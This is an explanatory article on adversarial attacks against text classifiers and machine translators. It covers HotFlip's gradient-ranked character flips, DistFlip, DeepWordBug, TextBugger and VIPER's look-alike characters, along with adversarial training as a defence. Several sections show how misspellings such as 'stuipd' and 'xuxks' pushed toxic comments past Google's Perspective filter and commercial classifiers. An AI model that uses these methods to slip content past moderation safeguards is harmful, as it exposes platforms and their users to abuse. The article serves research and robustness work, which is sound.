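# Word-substitution and character-perturbation attacks on text classifiers and machine translators

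## Adversarial examples and why text has no invisible change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model that got the original right gets the new version wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the model under attack is the target model. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image recognition. From about 2016 they began studying them in language, where the usual targets are machine translators and text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as "positive review" and "negative review". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for such attacks, gives a typical example. A classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rated it as negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

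*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Most work on text keeps to the narrower sense, in which the attacker starts from an original that the model handles correctly. Researchers who use this narrower sense face the difficulty of deciding how far the altered version may differ from the original.

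### Small changes to an image

A digital image reaches a model as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and an attacker can nudge any of them by a tiny amount. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and treated the attack as a minimisation problem. For an image $x$ with $m$ numbers, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

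$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. They found a change that was hard to see for every sample they tried, on every network. In one set of photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. Handwritten digits that noise had made hardly readable were still classified correctly about half the time, while adversarial versions with much smaller changes never were.

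Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the limit in the form that later work took up: no single number may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ (epsilon), written $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ for a perturbation $\eta$. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot record differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to anything below that. They also found a fast way to use up the allowance. The gradient of a model's error is a list that gives, for each input number, how steeply the error rises as that number rises. The attacker moves every number by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error:

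$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $J$ is the error, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. Their explanation is that the tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, and for a photograph $n$ is very large. The problem has outlasted the networks of that period: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it by a very small distance between original and altered input.

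The bound on $\epsilon$ hides the attack and also guarantees that the correct label stays the same, because two pictures that look the same to a person must have the same correct label. Attacks on text lack this guarantee, so someone has to check whether the correct label has changed.

### Why the image criterion fails for text

Models need numbers, so a program first converts each word into a vector. The simplest kind is the one-hot vector, which is as long as the whole vocabulary and holds a single 1 at the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. A word embedding is a much shorter vector of real numbers, which training arranges so that words from similar contexts lie near each other. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $p$ and $q$, which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles:

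$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

Text is discrete, with nothing between "film" and "movie", or between the letters *a* and *b*. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two problems this causes. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient to reduce that distance, because text cannot change in small steps.

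Embeddings are continuous, so they can be changed slightly in a way that words can't. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, improved classifiers by adding small perturbations to embeddings during training, which doesn't require turning the perturbed embeddings back into text. An attacker does have to produce text, and Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, point out that a perturbed embedding generally matches no word. The attacker therefore has to substitute a real word, whose embedding may be far from the original.

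Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, observe that people generally notice even one flipped character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, make the stronger claim that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The criterion used for images, that a change be imperceptible, would therefore rule out every attack on text if applied strictly.

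The available measures of distance between texts do not follow meaning, so requiring a small distance is a poor substitute for requiring an invisible change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that counting changed words treats replacing "good" with "great" the same as replacing it with "bad". Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, is worse here, since "good" is three edits from "bad" and four from "great". Ordinary embeddings also place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, because they occur in much the same contexts, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which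 a further processing step has adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.

*Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) notes that editing one or two words can significantly change a sentence's meaning. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and the classifier's answer moves from positive to negative, the classifier is right and the attack has found no error. Deleting a "not" has the same effect, whereas changing a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Anyone attacking a text model therefore has to show separately that the old answer is still correct.

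### From spam filters to film reviews

People were altering text to defeat classifiers well before anyone did it to images. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described how spammers fooled early filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through and makes them only if the gain exceeds the total cost. For example, a spammer gains nothing by disguising an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. The model limits changes by their cost to the spammer and does not account for whether the recipient notices them.

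Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. An attack that can read the target model's parameters and gradients is now called a white-box attack. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They start from the message that would make the best sales pitch and penalize each departure from it, with a larger penalty for removing the product's name than for removing most other words. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested adding words typical of legitimate mail. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either of two kinds of filter. If the attacker could first send test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a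 message look more like spam.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the work on images to text. Their target was an LSTM (a long short-term memory network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward) that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The white-box attack computes how the output responds to each coordinate of a word's embedding, which gives a direction that would weaken the current answer. Only the 10,000 words in the dictionary have embeddings, so the attack replaces the word with the dictionary word that lies most nearly in that direction from it. It then replaces further words until the classification flips.

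It flipped all 2,000 training reviews, at an average of about 9 changed words out of 71. The model was not a strong one: it had classified every training review correctly but only 78% of unseen ones. And the altered texts are strange. "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but nobody would take the sentence for normal English, and Papernot and colleagues left grammar and concealment to future work. (Accounts differ on who came first. Zhang and colleagues name Jia and Liang, who attacked reading-comprehension models in 2017; Wang and colleagues name Papernot's group, and the dates support them.)

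### The parts of an attack

Dozens of attacks followed, many of them closely related. The *TextAttack* library can rebuild 16 of them because, as Morris and colleagues observed, each one combines a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. Against a classifier, the goal may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Against a translator, it may be a particular mistake or a generally poor translation, often measured by BLEU, a score that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference and penalises output that is too short. In an example that Roth and colleagues use, the attacker wants "22°C" to appear in a German translation, and gets it by changing "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F".

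The transformation determines what the attacker can do to the text, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word. For replacements, it supplies a candidate set, the list of possible substitutes for one word. A constraint is a rule that the altered text must satisfy. If the thermometer example had to keep its meaning, changing "over" to "above" would be allowed, but changing the temperature to 102°F would not. The search method determines which combinations of changes to try. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidates for each has $11^{20}$ versions, or about $7\times10^{20}$, so no practical attack tries them all.

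Two figures usually summarize the result. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that find a text that fools the model and satisfies the constraints. After-attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly once every successful attack is applied. Both depend on all four parts, so one attack can score better than another only because its constraints are looser.

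The same targets and test data recur from paper to paper. Besides LSTMs, the commonest target is BERT, a network that Google released in 2018. It learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a large body of text, and further training then fits it to a particular task. These are the main datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| MR | single sentences from film reviews | positive or negative |
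| IMDB | whole film reviews | positive or negative |
| Yelp | customer reviews of businesses | positive or negative |
| AG News | short news items | world, sport, business, or science and technology |
| SNLI | pairs of sentences | whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither |

### What replaces invisibility

Text attacks need constraints to limit how far the input can change, as $\epsilon$ does for images. Gilmer and colleagues had already sorted attackers by what their inputs must preserve. Some may make only changes that nobody can detect, some may change anything but the content, and others need only produce an input that looks real. Morris and colleagues adapted this scheme to language and defined four kinds of constraint, which they illustrate by corrupting Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

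Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the grammar intact but breaks the constraint on semantics, because the line now means something else. Attackers want to keep the meaning mainly because the correct answer then usually stays the same. But a change can preserve the label without preserving the meaning. If "superb" becomes "decent" in a film review, readers may well still call the review positive (label preservation) while denying that it says the same thing (meaning preservation). Meaning preservation is normally the stricter test, but Morris and colleagues found an exception. For a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Translation has no classes to preserve, and Michel and colleagues propose a separate criterion for it, based on meaning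 in both languages. Automatic checks on meaning often rely on a sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which turns a whole sentence into a vector. The attack compares the vectors of the old and new sentences by cosine similarity and rejects any change that scores below a threshold.

A grammatical error can leave the meaning of a sentence unchanged, as in "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" Grammaticality would still matter to a plagiarist who wants to fool a plagiarism checker and hand in a presentable paper.

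An overlap constraint limits how much the two texts may differ as strings of characters, for instance by setting a maximum edit distance. "Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" violates it, although a patient reader can work out the original. This constraint suits attacks that use misspellings, which don't try to preserve grammaticality. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences preserve grammaticality but not overlap, while those that substitute synonyms generally aim to satisfy all four constraints.

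The last constraint is non-suspicion, which means that readers should not suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the sense and is tolerable grammar, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806, and a reader who knows Shakespeare will suspect a change. What counts as suspicious depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. Sometimes suspicion does no harm. People who download a pirated PDF know that the uploader has tampered with the file and do not care, provided they can still read it. Researchers disagree about how often an attack on text needs to go unnoticed.

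## HotFlip: using gradients to choose which letter to change

Papernot and colleagues' attack chose the dictionary word nearest to the direction it had computed. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead scores only changes that an attacker can make to a text, chiefly replacing one letter with another, and uses the gradient to rank all of them at once. It is a white-box attack on character-level models, which build a representation of each word from its letters instead of looking the word up in a fixed list.

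### Estimating the effect of one letter

The model receives each character as a one-hot vector whose length is the size of the alphabet $V$. Let $x_{ij}$ be the vector for the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word, and let $J(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ be the model's loss on the text $\mathbf{x}$ with correct label $\mathbf{y}$. For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so it rises as that probability falls.

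Changing letter $a$ to letter $b$, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, turns the 1 at $a$'s place into a 0 and the 0 at $b$'s place into a 1. That is the same as adding a vector with $-1$ at $a$ and $+1$ at $b$:

$$\vec{v}_{ijb} = (0,\ldots,\underbrace{-1}_{a},\ldots,\underbrace{+1}_{b},\ldots,0) \quad \text{at character } ij, \text{ and zeros everywhere else}$$

The sum $\mathbf{x}+\vec{v}_{ijb}$ is exactly the one-hot form of the altered text, so the attacker has no need to search for the nearest legal text afterwards. A first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current input, gives

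$$J(\mathbf{x}+\vec{v}_{ijb},\mathbf{y}) - J(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) \approx g \cdot \vec{v}_{ijb}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the original text. Only two entries of $\vec{v}_{ijb}$ differ from zero, so the product on the right shrinks to a subtraction. Write $g_{ij}(b)$ for the partial derivative of $J$ for letter $b$ at character $ij$. The best flip is the one with the largest estimated rise:

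$$\text{estimated rise in loss} = g_{ij}(b) - g_{ij}(a)$$

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the alphabet has three letters, the text is "at", and the derivatives of the loss are as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

| Position | a | t | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now "a") | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 (now "t") | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Changing the first letter to "t" should raise the loss by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and changing it to "o" should lower the loss by 0.6. Changing the second letter to "a" should raise the loss by 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, and changing it to "o" should raise it by 0.8, so the attacker chooses "o" and the word becomes "ao". The flip to "t" has the largest entry in the table, 0.9, but raises the loss by only 0.2 because the letter it replaces already has a derivative of 0.7. If the classifier had given the correct class a probability of 80%, its loss was about 0.22.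 The estimated new loss is 1.02, which corresponds to a probability of about 36%.

The loss has a derivative even for a letter that is not in the text, because the one-hot vector selects a row of an embedding table and the network can process any mixture of rows. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the current letter and its replacement, the estimate equals $(e_b - e_a)^T \nabla_e J$. This measures how far the move from $e_a$ to $e_b$ goes in the direction that raises the loss.

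All the derivatives come from one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. An attacker without gradients would have to run the model once for every possible flip. The gradient estimates are less accurate than those runs, because a gradient describes the loss only close to the current input, and a flip is a full jump from one letter to another.

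### Insertions, deletions and longer sequences of changes

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a chain of flips. In one of their examples, "past" becomes "pas!t" in two flips, because the fourth character changes from "t" to "!" and the blank after the word changes to "t". A deletion shifts the later letters to the left instead. Turning "ships" into "hips" takes five flips, because each of the first four positions takes the letter that followed it and the last position becomes blank.

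The score of such a chain is the sum of the estimates for its flips, divided by the length of the combined vector:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2N}}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(g_k(\text{new})-g_k(\text{old})\bigr)$$

Here $g_k$ holds the derivatives at the $k$-th character that changes, and $N$ is the number of flips, each of which contributes one $-1$ and one $+1$. The divisor is about 1.4 for an ordinary flip, 2 for "pas!t" and about 3.2 for "hips". Without this divisor, a long chain could outscore a single flip just because it has more terms.

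One change is often not enough to fool the classifier, and the gradient goes out of date as soon as the text changes. HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient after each change. Let $x_0$ be the original text and $x_t$ the text after the first $t$ changes. A sequence of $r$ changes then has the total score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{r} s(c_t;\, x_{t-1})$$

where $s(c_t;\, x_{t-1})$ is the estimated rise in loss from the $t$-th change, computed with the gradient at the text as it stood just before.

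HotFlip normally uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ best sequences of changes at each step, whereas a greedy search would keep only one. Beam search can therefore keep a change that helps only in combination with a later one. With a budget of $r$ changes, it needs about $b \times r$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every flip would take about $b \times r \times L \times |V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 changes, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the exact search needs about 2.8 million forward passes.

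### The attack on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four classes of equal size. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, which builds a representation of each word by sliding filters six characters wide along it, then passes the representations to an LSTM. The classifier was strong for its day, with an error rate of 8.27%.

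One test item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labeled it World with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled it Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. In an item about the British politician Gordon Brown, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" switched the label from World (75%) to Business (94%).

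In the main experiment, the attack used a beam of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters in an item. To protect the meaning, it was not allowed to turn a word into another word in the model's vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". This rule doesn't block real words that are missing from the vocabulary, which is presumably why the attack could change "ships" to "hips".

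Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer reached a chosen threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.9, beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially at high thresholds, and a black-box attack that tried random letter changes did worse than the gradient attack.

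At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character item, so the single-letter examples are best cases. About 80% of the changes were flips, and there were twice as many deletions as insertions.

To check that people could still read the altered text, Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three crowd workers label each of 600 items. The classifier had labelled the original version of every item correctly. Half of the items were unaltered, and the other half had changes that made the classifier mislabel them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

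Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the changes rarely alter the meaning of a sentence, but the workers were sorting news by topic. Their answers are evidence that the changes preserve the label, not that they preserve the meaning. The test also didn't measure whether the changes looked suspicious, and the capital letter at the end of "mooP" is easy to notice.

### Why one letter does so much damage

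A word-level classifier replaces every string outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown word" token. A character-level one computes a separate representation for any string at all, and Ebrahimi and colleagues examined where the altered words ended up. They listed the vocabulary words closest to each one by cosine similarity:

| Original | Altered | Nearest words in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
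| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

The original word was not among the five nearest words in any of these cases. A person who reads "loral" in a sentence about local elections uses the context to recover "local", but the network's representation has moved next to "moral". They attribute this to a character-level model filling its embedding space much more densely, which leaves more nearby points where a small change can produce a wrong answer.

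### Training on the attack's own output

HotFlip is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples while a model is training. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it for adversarial training, adding the altered texts with their correct labels to each batch. They compared this with ordinary training and two alternatives: Miyato and colleagues' method of perturbing embeddings, which they adapted to characters, and adversarial training on texts from the black-box attack, which changes letters at random. They then attacked all four classifiers on the full test set, using only flips and setting no minimum confidence.

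| Training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's output gave the lowest error on unaltered texts and the lowest attack success rate. The attack still succeeded against the trained classifier more than two-thirds of the time, and Ebrahimi and colleagues called the classifier's error under attack unacceptable.

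HotFlip attributes the classifier's remaining vulnerability after adversarial training to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. To save time, the training attack computed a single gradient and applied all its best flips at once, changing up to 20% of the characters, so it could not account for how one flip changes the effect of the next. The test attack used beam search and computed a fresh gradient after every flip, which made it stronger than any attack the classifier had trained on. The training attack also left out insertions and deletions, which are slower to generate by a factor equal to the maximum word length.

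A better search might succeed more often than 69.32% of the time. A mathematical guarantee would limit what any search could find, but guarantees against letter changes are still modest. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), the classifier labelled 69.6% of unaltered AG News items correctly, but the method could prove its answer both correct and safe from every one-character edit for only 34.5% of items. For two edits, the figure was 12.5%.

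### Flipping whole words

The same derivation works for words if $V$ is a vocabulary instead of an alphabet. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network that classified film-review sentences from the SST dataset as positive or negative. Without constraints, the flip that raises the loss most may well be from "good" to "bad".

For word substitutions, HotFlip required the embeddings of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and both words to have the same part of speech. The attack could not replace stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), because a substitute usually breaks the grammar, and it could not replace a word with another form of the same word.

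With these constraints and one or two flips per sentence, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. The constraints leave few substitutes for any word, and the gradient can only choose among those. They concluded that such examples are too scarce to be much of a threat to a word-level model. The TextAttack library's version of this attack keeps the two-word limit, the similarity threshold and the beam of 10.

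Some of the 41 expose a weakness in the classifier. One sentence called "Enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the model, though the review remained just as hostile. Others show that even strict constraints allow bad substitutions. "Culkin exudes none of the charm" became "culkin infuses none of the charm", which doesn't keep the original meaning and is hardly idiomatic English.

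### A faster version that needs no gradients

HotFlip searches from scratch for each text, without using what it found in earlier attacks. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a second neural network to imitate HotFlip, which is called distillation. They used comments from Wikipedia discussions that human raters had labelled toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful.

They first trained their own toxicity classifier, to which they had full access. They ran HotFlip on each of 13,815 toxic comments until this classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, consisting of the text before the flip, the position HotFlip chose and the letter it put there. From tens of thousands of these examples, the imitating network, DistFlip, learned to predict the next flip directly from the text, without a gradient from the target or a beam search.

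The gradient's estimate of the best flip can be wrong, so Gil and colleagues also built HotFlip+. This attack uses the gradient only to discard unpromising flips, then runs the classifier on the rest to measure their real effect. The table gives the average number of flips needed to change the classifier's answer, and the time per attack as a multiple of DistFlip's.

| Attack | Average flips | Relative time |
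|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 108 |
| DistFlip, trained on HotFlip+ | 5.05 | 1 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | not reported |

Doubling HotFlip's beam from 5 to 10 hardly helped, whereas measuring the real effects of flips reduced the number needed by more than a quarter. The gradient is evidently more useful for narrowing down the candidates than for identifying the best one. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) studies an attack on search systems that works on the same principle, taking the 100 best candidates by gradient and testing each one on the real model. DistFlip was faster but needed more flips, though about 15% of the comments, mostly ones that repeat profanities, account for much of its average. On the rest, it needed an average of 1.88 flips.

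A model that imitates HotFlip without needing gradients can also attack a classifier whose parameters are secret. Gil and colleagues tried this on Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that websites used to score comments for toxicity. They took 136 toxic comments, flipped letters until their own classifier was fooled, and submitted the results to Perspective. With an average of five flips per comment, the mean score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", though some of these moved only to "uncertain" (scores between 0.3 and 0.7). In one case, "sucks" became "xuxks" and the score fell from 0.93 to 0.22. The changes barely affected human annotators, who judged 89.8% of the original comments toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones.

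The 42% figure is for Perspective as it was in 2019. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Jigsaw repeatedly retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a successor that reads raw bytes. It handled disguised spellings better than the models they compared it with, although all of them lost accuracy. At launch, it served only ten newly added languages, not English. The 2019 test will soon be impossible to repeat, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

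### From letters to tokens

Most language models since BERT divide text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Later gradient searches over tokens descend from HotFlip. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) builds on it explicitly, and *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses HotFlip's estimate to write harder test texts for translators.

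HotFlip's way of ranking letter changes works only on character-level models, as Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. In a model that reads tokens, changing one letter can split a word into quite different tokens, and the gradient at the old tokens cannot be used to score that change. Their attack, Charmer, goes back to measuring the exact loss but narrows down the positions first. It inserts a space at each position in turn, measures how much the loss changes, and keeps the 20 most sensitive positions. It then tests every character at those positions, makes the most damaging change, and repeats the process. Against a BERT classifier on AG News, Charmer succeeded in 98.51% of its attacks, with an average of 3.68 character edits.

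## Misspellings without gradients, and characters that look the same

An outsider can usually mount only a black-box attack on a commercial classifier. Without the gradients that HotFlip needs, the attacker has to find out by trial which words affect the classification.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues attacked Perspective by hand in February 2017, soon after its launch. Perspective is the toxicity scorer that Gil and colleagues later attacked with DistFlip. Hosseini's team took nine phrases from its demonstration website and misspelled the insults until the scores dropped. "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when "stupid" became "stuipd", and another phrase fell from 86% to 2% with "st.upid". All nine phrases started between 79% and 91% and ended between 2% and 20%.

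A misspelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of them. When Hosseini and colleagues altered the insults at random, the changes were less effective against Perspective. Their nine hand-altered phrases don't establish a success rate. In another of their tests, "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, which suggests that the score depended heavily on single words. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a study of such negations, reports that the service had not significantly improved since.

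### DeepWordBug: rank the words, then misspell them

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated the search. Their attack, DeepWordBug, first estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer. Let $F$ be the classifier's confidence in that answer, and let the blank stand for an unknown word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", three possible scores are:

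| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Replace-1 | $F$(This is definitely my favorite restaurant) − $F$(This is definitely my ___ restaurant) |
| Temporal head | $F$(This is definitely my favorite) − $F$(This is definitely my) |
| Temporal tail | $F$(favorite restaurant) − $F$(restaurant) |

The head score leaves out everything after the word and the tail score leaves out everything before it, so Gao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two.

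DeepWordBug then works down the ranking and makes one small edit to each word by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. "Computer" can become "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". The attack stops when it reaches a fixed limit on edits. It never checks whether an edit worked, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

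A word-level classifier usually treats a misspelled word as unknown and loses whatever the original word contributed. Its dictionary typically holds no more than 50,000 words, while there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, so few misspellings match another word. Gao and colleagues' results therefore changed little with the kind of edit they used, or with whether the dictionary held 5,000 words or 20,000.

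Across eight datasets, with up to 30 edits allowed, a word-level LSTM lost an average of 68% of its original accuracy when the attack chose words by the tail score. It lost only 7% when the words to misspell were chosen at random, and 16% when they were chosen by the size of the gradient, even though that method uses the model's internals. A character-level network, which has no entry for unknown words, still lost 48% with the Replace-1 score.

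However, 30 edits is a lot for a short text. On AG News, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, but the average item has only 41 words, so the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of them. The result on a collection of spam and ordinary email is more impressive, because 30 edits affected about 16% of the words in an average message and accuracy still fell from 96.4% to 25.8%.

### TextBugger: test every edit before making it

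DeepWordBug picks its misspellings blindly. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, spent more queries on each word and changed far fewer words. Their black-box attack has three steps:

1. Submit each sentence of the document separately, discard any that the classifier labels differently from the whole, and start with the one that gets the highest confidence.
2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn, and rank the words by how far the confidence drops.
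3. Make five altered versions of the top word, submit them all, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most. Then move on to the next word.

TextBugger stops when the label changes, and gives up if the USE similarity between the original and altered documents falls to 0.8. Its five versions of "foolish" are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" (with a zero) and "silly". The last is a word substitution, so TextBugger is not purely a character attack, though it chose substitution less often than most types of misspelling.

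Li and colleagues ran both attacks on commercial services. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words each time.

| Service | Texts | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | IMDB reviews | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | IMDB reviews | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson | IMDB reviews | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Google Cloud NLP | IMDB reviews | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
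| Google Perspective | Wikipedia comments | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |

The IMDB reviews in the data have about 216 words each, so the attack on Amazon's service needed to change only two or three words per review. Perspective resisted the attack better than the review classifiers did, but this larger test confirmed that the 2017 result with nine phrases was not due to chance.

Li and colleagues also showed original and altered texts to 297 crowd workers, who gave the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered versions. The changes evidently preserve the label, but it is less clear whether they escape suspicion. When asked to mark anything suspicious or inappropriate, the workers found 30.1% of the added errors and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the changes are inconspicuous, but 30.1% is the detection rate for single edits.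 If a reader had a 30% chance of noticing each edit independently, they would notice at least one in a text with five edits about 83% of the time.

### Letters with a similar shape

The zero in "fo0lish" can stand in for an "o" because it looks like one. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built an attack on this kind of resemblance. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text and, with a fixed probability, replaces each character with one that looks similar. It needs no queries. They tried three sources of replacements: characters whose 24-by-24-pixel images are similar, characters whose official descriptions name the same letter, and a hand-picked "easy" set that adds one accent or other mark to each letter, such as "ĉ" for "c".

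Six people then tried to type out the original sentences. Even when VIPER altered 80% of the characters, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, whichever source VIPER used. With the easy set, they reproduced 75% of sentences exactly, about the same as the 72.5% they reproduced from unaltered text, where the only errors were copying mistakes.

The models fared much worse. When VIPER used the official descriptions and altered 40% of the characters, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their normal accuracy. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when only 10% of the characters changed. Performance fell least on toxicity classification, but its measure cannot fall far, since a classifier that gives every comment the same answer still scores 0.5 out of 1. The easy set harmed the models as much as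 the descriptions did, though people found it much easier to read. A model that has never learned what letters look like may treat "ĉ" as no more similar to "c" than a Chinese character is.

Anyone can see the accents, of course. VIPER's texts are readable, but they don't pass for normal English.

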